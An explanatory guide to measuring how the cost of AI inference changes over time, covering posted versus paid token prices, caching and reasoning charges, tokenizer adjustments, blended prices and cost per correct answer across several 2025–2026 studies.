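# Measuring how the cost of AI inference changes over time

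## What an AI cost trend measures

AI inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek sell inference by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word, and publish their prices per million tokens. Several groups of researchers have used those prices to estimate how fast AI is getting cheaper. Forecasters want these estimates to help predict when a model can do a job for less than a person would charge. Economists who compile price statistics want them too, because software is a growing part of what firms buy.

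The published estimates seem to contradict one another. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, presents a price index that falls by about 40% a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, finds that the cost of getting the best available score on a test has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

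These figures describe different prices. A cost trend always holds something fixed over time. It can follow the price of one product, of a given level of capability, or of whichever model is the best on the market at the time. This choice largely determines the trend.

Prices hardly change for a buyer who stays with one model. Zhu tracked each model's posted price from month to month between January 2025 and July 2026 and found a fall of about 7% a year. Among the proprietary models in their data, Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a company changing a model's token price. The market improves through new models, which companies tend to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass, so a comparison that only follows old products misses the improvement.

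The price trend is very different for a buyer who needs work of a certain quality and does not care which model supplies it. To measure that trend, researchers usually fix a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and find the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date. Roodman and Bye estimate that in January 2025 a model from OpenAI's o3 series cost 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. That price fell faster than most. The 13-fold figure is the average over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks from 2023 onwards.

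Zhu's 40% figure also holds capability constant, so something else must explain why it differs from the 13-fold figure. Part of the difference comes from what each study prices. Roodman and Bye use the cheapest way to reach a given score and measure the cost per question. Zhu includes all the benchmarked models on sale, whatever their price, and measures the price per token. The two studies also cover different years.

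Some buyers always want the best model available, usually called a frontier model. For them, neither the product nor the capability stays fixed, and the cost can rise even while every individual capability gets cheaper. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the record score costs 10 times as much as before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that a new capability is expensive per use at first, but that the cost of the same capability then falls rapidly.

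### What providers charge for

Providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. Input tokens are the text given to the model, including the question, instructions and any attached documents. Output tokens are the text the model generates, and they cost more because the hardware can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to produce the output one token at a time. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) reports that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for Anthropic's Opus and six times as much for OpenAI's Sol and Luna models. The same note puts the length of a token at roughly three to four characters.

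Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and stored, so that a repeated prompt does not need the full computation again. Gundlach and colleagues put its price at around a tenth of the ordinary input price. Some providers charge extra to store the text. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, lists rates for Anthropic's Sonnet of $2.50 per million tokens for five minutes of storage and $4.00 for an hour.

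Caching hardly matters for a chatbot that answers one short question, but it matters a great deal for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and takes in the growing record of its own work at each one. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down a coding agent's tokens and spending at the list prices of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. With the agent reasoning as little as possible, cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the bill, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the bill. Those shares imply that one output token cost about as much as five fresh input tokens, or fifty cached ones. Any single figure for the price of a token therefore depends on an assumed mix of cached input, fresh input and output.

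Reasoning tokens complicate the bill further. Many current models generate a lot of reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it at the output rate even when they hide it from the user. Users can often adjust the amount through a setting called reasoning effort. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that, in the runs it examined with reasoning switched on, reasoning took a median of 94.7% of all spending on generated tokens. The share rises with effort. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, it rose from 76.7% at the "high" setting to 85.5% at the next setting up. Across the models in the study, the extra effort brought small gains in accuracy. The same model at the same posted price can therefore cost very different amounts per question, so a cost comparison has to state the effort setting along with the model's name.

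Models also differ in who may run them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and any company can download them and sell access. Only the developer and its chosen partners sell access to a closed model. Hosts of the same open-weight model compete on price, so Gundlach and colleagues expect its price to stay close to the cost of the hardware that runs it.

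### Four quantities called cost

People use "the cost of AI" to mean what the provider spends, the price it asks, what the buyer pays per token, or what the buyer pays to complete a task. These four amounts can change at different rates, and some are much easier for outsiders to observe than others.

The provider's cost of serving is what it spends on chips, electricity and data centres to produce the tokens it sells. Providers do not publish this cost. The closest public figures are company totals, such as those in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before its stock market listing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) uses that prospectus to report second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion, a ratio of 2.08. The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, and Anthropic attributed the decline mainly to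 $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Sacra adds that the compute figure includes spending on things other than customers' requests, so it cannot be used to calculate a gross margin or the cost of a million tokens from a particular model. Prices for open-weight models are a better guide to the cost of serving if competition keeps them near cost, but only for those models.

The posted price is the public list price per million tokens. Archived web pages preserve past prices, and Zhu collected 21,024 of these prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. On 23 September 2026, for example, DeepSeek listed its V4 Pro model at $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. Both are peak rates, and the input rate is for uncached text. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) used them to calculate the cost of its experiments, without applying the discounts for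 cached text and off-peak hours.

Buyers can pay much less than the list price. At list prices, a job on V4 Pro with a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $1.52. If nine tenths of the input were cached and billed at a tenth of the input price, the job would cost about 45 cents. Outsiders can often read the terms of such discounts but don't know how much buyers use them, and the terms that large customers negotiate are mostly private. The public record doesn't show whether discounts grew or shrank over the period. Zhu notes that if they grew, the prices buyers paid fell faster than list prices, and if they shrank, the prices buyers paid fell more slowly.

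Finally, a trend can measure what the buyer pays for a finished task, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the task takes. A model at $2 per million tokens that needs 40,000 tokens costs 8 cents, while a model at $8 per million that needs 5,000 costs 4 cents. *Token Arena* (2026) accounts for failed attempts by dividing the cost of an attempt by the model's accuracy, which gives dollars per correct answer. If the first model is right only half the time, it costs 16 cents per correct answer.

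Buyers can work this out from their own records. Everyone else depends on evaluators who publish token counts along with scores, and even those evaluators mostly estimate the cost. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on video post-production, estimated that its full set of runs cost about $7,477. It sorted the logged tokens into five kinds and applied list prices, without using provider invoices. Old token counts are scarcer than old prices. Zhu tried to build an index of cost per completed task, but the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, and the series could not show whether the cost had risen or fallen.

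The published trends are based on posted prices, or on posted prices multiplied by the tokens a benchmark consumed. They give little direct information about what inference costs to produce. A provider that sells below cost to win customers lowers the price trend just as a better chip does, and Zhu warns that list prices may be far from cost in a market with subsidised and strategic pricing.

### Converting one rate into another

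Studies in this field report their results in at least four units, and the choice of unit can make a modest difference look enormous or a large one look slight. If a price falls by a factor of F in a year, it ends the year at 1/F of its starting level, so the percentage fall is 1 − 1/F. The log rate r is the natural logarithm of F, ln F, so F equals e to the power r. The price halves in 12 × ln 2 / ln F months, or about 8.3 divided by the log rate.

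| Estimate | Annual factor | Log rate | Fall per year | Fall per quarter | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same product | 1.07 | 0.07 | 7% | 2% | 10 years |
| Zhu, same capability | 1.67 | 0.51 | 40% | 12% | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, same capability, low end | 5 | 1.61 | 80% | 33% | 5.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, same capability, high end | 10 | 2.30 | 90% | 44% | 3.6 months |
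| Roodman and Bye, same capability | 13 | 2.56 | 92% | 47% | 3.2 months |

Growth rates work the same way with the sign reversed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and also expresses this rate as a doubling every 9 months and as 0.40 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so multiplying 0.40 by 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, gives a log rate of 0.92.

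A change over a period other than a year can be converted to a yearly one by dividing its natural logarithm by the number of months and multiplying by twelve. Roodman and Bye give the fall from 30 cents to 0.04 cents on GPQA Diamond as 725-fold, which has a logarithm of 6.59. Over 18 months, that is 4.39 a year, or a factor of about 81.

Percentages obscure the differences between fast declines because no price can fall by more than 100%. A tenfold fall (90%) looks close to a hundredfold fall (99%). Measured in log rates, Epoch AI's decline is five times as fast as Oxford's (2.56 a year against 0.51), but the equivalent percentages, 92% and 40%, make it look only a little over twice as fast. A price falling at the Oxford rate takes five years to drop as far as it would in one year at Epoch AI's rate.

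Averaging percentages gives the wrong result for a related reason. Suppose a price of $100 falls by 50% in one year and by 99% in the next. It ends at 50 cents, a 200-fold fall. The two percentages average 74.5%, but two years at that rate would leave the price at $6.50. Averaging the yearly factors, 2 and 100, gives 51, which overstates the fall, since two years at that rate would bring the price down to about 4 cents. The log rates, 0.69 and 4.61, average 2.65, which is a factor of 14.1 a year and gives the correct 200-fold fall over two years.

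Averaging over products instead of years can cause the same problem. If one model's price doubles while another's halves, the price ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their ordinary mean is 1.25, an apparent rise of 25%. If the two periods are swapped, the mean is still 1.25, so prices appear to rise in both directions. The geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms, gives 1, or no change. Zhu uses it to combine the monthly price ratios of models that stay on sale.

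## Recording prices that can be compared over time

Each row of a price history records one price on one date, and rows are comparable only if they describe the same kind of purchase. Providers sell a single model at several speeds, through several hosts and with several discounts, so a researcher who copies one number per model can easily compare a discounted price in one month with a full price in another.

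### One row for each offer

Prices should be recorded by endpoint, meaning one model offered by one host on stated terms. For a closed model, the developer's own endpoint is usually enough. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that hosts of the same closed model charge almost identical prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many hosts.

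Prices for open-weight models vary much more, with a standard deviation across hosts as high as 1.7 times the mean for some models. Faster hosts tend to charge more, and a host can also limit prompt length or run the model at lower numerical precision, so the cheapest offer may be a slightly worse product. It is best to record every host's price and apply the same selection rule at all dates. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest host to approximate the lowest price at which the market would supply the model. The median host would also be defensible, but changing rules partway through would make the recorded price change even if no host changed its price.

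The cheapest-host rule can make old models seem to get more expensive. Suppose two hosts charge 20 cents and 60 cents for the same model, and the cheaper one stops offering it. The lowest price triples, although neither host changed its price. Gundlach and colleagues found several such increases and left them out of their analysis. That makes sense in a study of technical progress, but a customer who depends on the old model does pay more. Recording each host in a separate row lets a researcher see why the lowest price rose and decide later whether to count the increase.

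Open-weight prices also need more frequent checks. In the OpenRouter data, 5.5% of them changed in a given week, compared with 1.8% of closed-model prices. At those rates, if changes were independent from week to week, an open-weight price would have about a 52% chance of changing within a quarter, and a closed-model price about 21%.

The main source for past prices is the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages. Gundlach and colleagues used its copies of pages from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and lists their prices. Many copies failed to load, and they warn that records six months apart could distort the estimated trend. Demirer and colleagues have OpenRouter prices from July 2023 onward, but the data has gaps until November 2024 and includes prices for each host only after April 2025. When a new price first appears after a gap, the record should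 give the interval in which the price could have changed.

A provider's live page is weak evidence of its past prices. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at an introductory $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and planned to raise them to $3 and $15 on 1 September. On 10 August it made the introductory prices permanent and edited the launch announcement to match. A note at the foot of the page records the edit, but many price pages have no such note, so each row should point to a saved copy of the page.

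Model names can also make prices hard to compare, because companies sometimes test a model on OpenRouter under a false name before its release, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-4.1 as "Optimus Alpha". Gundlach and colleagues discarded benchmark results that did not identify the exact version of the model.

Anthropic's price sheet, *Claude Model Pricing*, lists each combination of service tier, region and prompt length on its own line, which is a good format to copy. The example below uses that format with a few added fields. Its prices are those for Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's *Pricing* page in November 2026.

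| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of the record, and dates the price applies | November 2026; no end date announced |
| Model and version | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Host | Anthropic's own service |
| Tier and region | Standard; global |
| Prompt lengths covered | All, up to 1 million tokens |
| Input and output, per million tokens | $4.00 and $20.00 |
| Writing to the cache, per million tokens | $5.00 for 5 minutes; $8.00 for an hour |
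| Reading from the cache, per million tokens | $0.20 |
| Tokenizer | Newer version, about 30% more tokens for the same text |
| Type of price | Regular, neither free nor promotional |
| Evidence | Saved copy of the page |

### The mix behind a blended price

Many studies reduce such a row to a blended price, one figure per million tokens. It is an average of the separate prices, weighted by the share of each kind of token:

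blended price = (fresh share × input price) + (cached share × cache-read price) + (output share × output price)

The shares add up to 1. The common 3:1 blend assumes three input tokens for every output token and no caching. For Opus 5.5, this gives (3 × $4 + $20) / 4, or $8.00. A 1:1 blend gives $12.00, which is 50% more for the same model on the same day.

Agent work has a very different mix of input and output. The last row of the table uses 89.9% cached input, 6.5% fresh input and 3.6% output, the shares from the coding agent in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* The table compares Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5, which costs $5 for input, $25 for output and 50 cents for cache reads.

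| Mix of tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1, no caching | $10.00 | $8.00 | 20% |
| 1:1, no caching | $15.00 | $12.00 | 20% |
| 3:1, nine tenths of input cached | $6.96 | $5.44 | 22% |
| Coding agent | $1.67 | $1.16 | 31% |

The coding agent's price is about a seventh of the standard blend. Caching explains only part of the gap, as the third row shows. Most of the rest arises because output makes up a small share of the agent's tokens. These figures leave out the charge for writing to the cache. With that charge included, the Opus 5.5 price would be $1.22 if the agent cached all its fresh input for five minutes.

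The choice of ratio always affects the level of a blended price, but it affects the trend only when input and output prices change by different proportions. Both prices fell by a fifth between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so the first two rows agree. Often the two prices change by different proportions. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) records that in August OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $4 and the output price from $30 to $20. The input price therefore fell by 20%, while the blended price fell by 29% at a 3:1 ratio of input to output and by 31% at 1:1. No single ratio suits all models either, since Demirer and colleagues found that output cost three times as much as input at the median, and between two and five times as much for half of models.

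A blended price that ignores caching can fail to reflect a price cut. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at its predecessor's input and output prices, $10 and $50, but lowered the price of cache reads from $1.00 to $0.25. Both models cost $20 on a 3:1 blend, but with the coding agent's mix, the price falls by 20%, from $3.35 to $2.67. Woolf estimates a saving of 70–75%, reasoning that cache reads make up 96–99% of a coding agent's token spending. That share seems too high if it refers to dollars, and is more plausible if it refers to tokens. At the old prices, cache reads would reach 96% of an agent's bill only if it read at least 1,200 cached tokens for every token it wrote.

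Historical cache prices are scarce. OpenRouter began reporting them only recently, and a7om, a company that sells a price index, reports in *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize* that it found a cached rate on only about one in five of the offers it tracks. Gundlach and colleagues had no historical cache prices, so they applied current ones to earlier dates for their software benchmark, where caching was a significant part of the cost. Cache prices also can't be reliably inferred from the price of fresh input. Cached input still costs a tenth as much as fresh input for most of Anthropic's models, but a fortieth as much for Fable 5.2, so assuming a tenth would overstate that model's cached price fourfold.

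Providers also charge differently for storage. Anthropic adds a fee each time a customer writes to the cache, while Google charges for each hour the text stays there. Converting one scheme into the other requires assuming how long customers keep the text and how often they reuse it.

### Tiers, surcharges and temporary prices

Most providers sell the same model at several speeds. Anthropic halves its prices for batch work, which it may process later, and doubles them for a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. At a 3:1 ratio of input to output tokens, a million Opus 5.5 tokens therefore cost $4 in batch mode, $8 in standard mode and $16 in fast mode. For one Google model, a million input tokens cost 37.5 cents in the "flex" tier and $1.35 in the "priority" tier at the end of 2026. Anthropic also charges 10% more to keep the computation in the United States. A price history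 should follow one tier in one region throughout, normally standard service at the global price.

Some prices depend on the length of the prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 10 cents per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and 50 cents for longer ones. The higher rate applies to the whole request, so a prompt of 90,000 tokens costs 0.9 cents and one of 110,000 costs 5.5 cents. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog that tracks model prices, compares Haiku with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember. All three cost the same for short prompts, but at 300,000 tokens Luna costs 20 cents per million, Ember 30 cents and Haiku 50 cents, so a table that lists only the short-prompt price would leave out these differences.

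Providers also add and remove these surcharges. In October 2025 Anthropic had separate long-prompt prices for its Sonnet models, but it now charges the standard rate at any length for most newer ones. A price history that covers only short prompts would miss that change, which affects a fair amount of use. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?*, based on payments the company handles for its business customers, classed nearly a fifth of Anthropic tokens in April 2026 as long-context.

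Each row should hold both the launch price and any planned later price, with their dates. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 at $2 for input and $10 for output, and announced at the same time that both prices would double on 1 December. Recording only the launch price would make the model look half as expensive as it is now. Recording only the planned price can be just as wrong, since the planned rise for Sonnet 5 never took effect. Google also gave the Argon discount by returning half of a customer's net spending as credits, so the same input can appear in the accounts at $2 or $4.

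Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case. Customers who buy through Amazon's marketplace pay in units worth one cent each, and a discount reduces the number of units on the bill, so the discount can't be worked out from the price per unit. A history of posted prices cannot correct for these discounts and should be labelled as a history of posted prices.

Subscriptions belong in a separate series because their price per token depends on how much each customer uses them. The monthly fee is the same for light and heavy use, up to the plan's limits. Willison reports that in October 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began giving subscribers on plans of $100 or more a month credits for metered use equal in value to their fee. For a customer who would have bought that much metered use anyway, the subscription is in effect free.

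Free endpoints should also stay out of the main series. Gundlach and colleagues removed prices of zero, which they took to be mostly promotional offers. Including them would set the lowest price to zero, and a decline to zero has no finite annual factor or log rate. Free endpoints may also come with different terms from paid ones. Google uses free-tier requests, but not paid ones, to improve its products, and many free offers on OpenRouter limit how much a customer can use.

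### When the tokenizer changes

A tokenizer is the part of a language model system that splits text into tokens. Developers sometimes replace it when they release a new model. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into more pieces, an unchanged price per token is a price rise. To compare the two models, multiply the new price by the ratio of token counts:

adjusted price = new price per token × (new token count / old token count)

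Anthropic documented such a change when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. It kept the prices of Opus 4.6, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but disclosed that the same input would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. Input that was a million tokens long under Opus 4.6 and cost $5 could therefore cost up to $6.75 under Opus 4.7. The tokenizer also splits the model's output, so output that was a million tokens long could rise from $25 to as much as $33.75 if it expanded by the same ratio.

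Customers' bills rose by somewhat less than the maximum. Summerville's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, an analysis for OpenRouter, found that costs rose by 12–27% for usage that moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, except for short prompts. But individual texts can fall outside Anthropic's range. Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* cites Willison's count of the model's own system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), which came to 46% more tokens.

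The same adjustment reduces a later price cut from a third to 13%. Sonnet 5 costs $2 for input, compared with $3 for Sonnet 4.6, but Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that the new model produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. This makes the adjusted price $2.60. If Anthropic had charged the planned $3, the adjusted price would have been $3.90, a rise of 30%.

Opus 5.5 uses 30% more tokens than Opus 4.6 for the same text, so its adjusted price is $5.20 for input, up from $5, and $26 for output, up from $25. Its list price of $4 for input makes it seem 20% cheaper. Of the prices for using the model, only cached input is cheaper for the same text, at 26 cents instead of 50. Much of the apparent fall in Opus prices during 2026 therefore disappears when the price is for a fixed amount of text.

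Running a fixed set of documents through both tokenizers gives the ratio of their token counts, which should be recorded separately for prose, code and other languages. Anthropic provides a token-counting tool for this. The provider's summary is a fallback, but its wording can change. The price page gave the increase as up to 35% in June 2026 and as about 30% in November. Token prices are also hard to compare between companies, because a million OpenAI tokens and a million Anthropic tokens may hold different amounts of text. Calculating the price per million characters of a standard sample avoids this problem.

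This adjustment covers only how a given text is split into tokens. A new model may also write more or less text to solve the same problem. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently than Opus 4.6 on an internal coding test, despite its new tokenizer.

### What buyers actually pay

Posted prices don't reflect customers' choice of models, discounts or use of caching, so the average price paid per token can be far lower. Ramp's customers paid an average of 62 cents per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. The posted price per million tokens was $3 for input alone, or $6 for a blend of three input tokens for every output token.

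Ramp attributes the gap to caching in one place and to both caching and volume in another. If caching were the only cause, a customer paying posted prices would need to take more than 88% of its input from the cache to bring the average input price down to 62 cents, before paying for any output. Ramp reports cache rates above 80% for work that reuses the same material and below 20% for work with new inputs each time, so discounts or cheaper tiers may well have contributed.

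Posted prices still gave a good estimate of the relative cost of two Anthropic models. Customers paid $1.00 for Opus 4.6, so Sonnet cost them 62% as much as Opus, close to the 60% implied by the price list. This would happen if customers used a similar mix of tokens with both models.

Changes in the average price paid are harder to interpret. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the average at $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents in September, a fall of 41%. Prices came down over this period, but customers also moved to cheaper models. Suppose half of all tokens go to a model that costs $2 per million and half to one that costs 50 cents. If the expensive model's share drops to a quarter, the average falls by 30%, from $1.25 to about 88 cents, with no change in either price. An OpenRouter executive told Phillips (2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*) that more agent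 work raises the share of cached tokens, which also lowers the average.

The available series also cover different customers. Ramp's index follows American businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, the average was 48 cents for OpenAI and 90 cents for Anthropic, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). An index from the data company Silicon Data, which also reflects the move to open-weight models, peaked at $2.07 in late May and fell 54% by late October. YipitData, which tracks customers of Amazon's cloud service and of OpenRouter, found a decline of only 6% between January and the end of May. Most of the fall in 2026 seems to have come after that, though Ramp's series had already peaked by March.

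Demirer and colleagues provide the most detailed public evidence for 2025. They weighted each model's posted price on OpenRouter by the number of tokens customers used. The average input price stayed near $1 per million tokens, while the average output price moved between about $2 and $4. Meanwhile, the model supplying the median token improved steadily, from 0.30 to 0.44 on Artificial Analysis's index. Each level of performance became cheaper, but customers spent the savings on better models, which kept the average price steady.

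These averages account for customers' choice of model but not for discounts. They also overstate what customers paid, because the OpenRouter data do not identify cached tokens. OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that it handles just under 1% of all inference, and its customers are mostly app developers and young companies. Programming accounts for nearly half of its recent tokens. Demirer and colleagues checked their results on other buyers using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which show each firm's daily use, including cached tokens, from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but they could choose only from the models Microsoft hosted, which at the time included none from Anthropic or Google.

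A researcher would need monthly spending and token counts for each model and type of token to separate changes in price from changes in what customers buy. Ramp's April 2026 figures for individual models are a start. Tracking the same models over time would remove the effect of customers moving to cheaper ones, but the average price paid per token could still fall simply because customers cached more of their input.

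## From price per token to cost per completed task

The cost of one attempt at a task adds up the tokens of each type, times their prices, over every call to the model:

cost per attempt = sum over all model calls of (fresh input × input price + cached input × cache-read price + output × output price)

Output includes reasoning tokens. Fees for writing to the cache or for tools such as web search also belong in the total.

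Because an agent rereads the record of its earlier work at each call, its total input grows much faster than the number of calls. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to the record, an agent rereads 45,000 tokens over ten calls and 190,000 over twenty. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Raising the model's reasoning effort nearly doubled the average number of calls per task, from 14.7 to 28.4, but more than tripled spending on input, from 17 to 60 cents per task.

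### Paying for failed attempts

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, gave that name to the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer, a measure that *Token Arena* also reports:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / probability of success

If each attempt succeeds with probability R, a buyer who keeps trying needs 1/R attempts on average, so the formula divides by R.

Suppose model A charges $10 per million output tokens, uses 2,000 of them per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Model B charges $2, uses 15,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. Ignoring input tokens, an attempt costs 2 cents with A and 3 cents with B. Dividing by the success rate gives 2.5 cents per correct answer with A and 5 cents with B, so B costs twice as much per correct answer even though its price per token is a fifth of A's.

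The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a model has the same chance of success after a failure as before it. This is reasonable for repeated attempts at one problem, but not if R is an average over a whole benchmark. Suppose B succeeds 90% of the time on half the problems and 30% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 60%, but a correct answer costs 3.3 cents on the easy problems and 10 cents on the hard ones. The mean is 6.7 cents, not the 5 cents the formula gives. If B can never solve some of the problems, retrying them adds to the cost without producing any correct answers.

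Failures tend to fall on the same problems. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, ran Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. With no effort setting specified in the request, the model was right 91% of the time but got one problem wrong on all five tries. If failures were spread evenly over the problems, the chance of getting a given problem wrong five times would be about 1 in 200,000. Erol and colleagues account for this uneven distribution by calculating the cost-of-pass for each problem separately and then averaging. Dividing total spending by the number of correct answers is simpler, but gives only the average cost of the correct answers the model produced.

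The formula also assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer for free. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) extends it to a checker that costs money and sometimes accepts wrong answers:

cost per accepted answer = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) / probability that the checker accepts

Suppose a check costs 1 cent and passes every correct answer, but also passes a quarter of the wrong ones. Model A's answers pass 85% of the time, each accepted answer costs 3.5 cents, and about 6% of accepted answers are wrong. Model B's answers pass 70% of the time, each accepted answer costs 5.7 cents, and 14% of accepted answers are wrong. A weak checker hurts the less accurate model more because that model produces more wrong answers that can pass.

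Using AI models as checkers can be expensive too. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), models reviewed agents' work on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the agents then revised it. With one reviewer and one round of review, the agents solved 62.7% of tasks at 47 cents per attempt. With four rounds, they solved 66.1% at 77 cents per attempt, which raised the cost per solved task from 75 cents to $1.16. More than half of the extra money paid for the agents' own work, including revisions, and the rest paid for the reviews.

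### The human expert as a fallback

The cost-of-pass is infinite for a problem that no model can solve. Erol and colleagues therefore let the buyer hire a human expert, and assumed the expert always succeeds. They estimated the expert's fee from typical hourly pay and the time a problem takes. An AIME problem takes about 12 minutes at up to $100 an hour, so the fee is up to about $20. For each problem they took the lower of the model's cost and the expert's fee, then averaged these amounts over the benchmark.

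The study tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025, with eight attempts at each problem. For each model type, the table gives the lowest average cost that any single model achieved, with the expert as a fallback.

| Benchmark | Expert alone | Lightweight model | Large model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.0011 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $3.50 | $0.16 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
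| BBQ (questions about social bias) | $0.10 | $0.007 | $0.006 | $0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | $58 | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | $12 | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 | $20 | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

Erol and colleagues conclude that lightweight models are the best value for basic arithmetic, large models for knowledge-based questions, and reasoning models for difficult mathematics. The results for addition and difficult mathematics are clear. The case for large models is weaker, since a reasoning model was cheapest on GPQA Diamond and large models were cheapest only on BBQ, by a small margin.

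The expert's fee makes up most of the larger figures. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model on AIME, cost about 2 cents per attempt. Its average of $2.03 is what a buyer would pay if the expert had to solve 3 of the 30 problems at $20 each and the model solved the rest for a few cents each. When Erol and colleagues used Indian pay rates, which cut the expert's fee to $4.55, o3-mini's average fell to 49 cents.

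Their decline rates date from 2025 and cover only May 2024 to February 2025. The lowest available cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME, equivalent to 25-fold and 3.2-fold a year. On hard benchmarks, the cost falls mostly when a new model solves a problem that previously needed the expert, and cheaper tokens make little difference. The halving times also describe only the part of the cost above the fitted curve's floor. They are therefore not directly comparable with rates from studies that track the price of a fixed score.

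Random guessing scores well under this method on multiple-choice tests because the method treats checking answers as free. Erol and colleagues told a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond, and its cost was 0.02 cents per question, far below every genuine attempt. It needs about four guesses per question, but the guesses cost almost nothing and checking them adds nothing. One remedy they suggest is to require several correct answers in a row. A random guesser gets three in a row on a four-option question 1.6% of the time, compared with 73% for a model that is right 90% of the time.

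### When the cheaper model costs more

A model with a lower price per token often costs more to run on the same task. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on twelve tasks, including mathematics, science questions, programming and agent work. In 32% of the comparisons between two models on the same task, the model with the lower listed price cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but cost 38% more across all the tasks. If both models used a similar mix of input and output tokens, Gemini must have used about seven times as many.

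A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task, mainly because it uses more reasoning tokens. In an earlier version of the study, Chen and colleagues gave an AIME problem to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, and both solved it in much the same way. GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. At $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 and $3 for Gemini, the output cost 1.4 cents and 3.7 cents. That version covered nine tasks and found such reversals in 22% of comparisons. When the researchers excluded the cost of reasoning tokens, the number of reversals fell by 70%. The later version also covers agents, whose cost also depends on the number of steps they take. One model may take ten times as many steps as another.

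The largest reversal was on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, where Gemini 3 Flash cost $219.50 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $7.84, a 28-fold difference, even though Haiku's price per token was higher. But Haiku ran with extended reasoning switched off. Gemini cost 6.2 times as much on that test as GPT-5.2, which also used reasoning.

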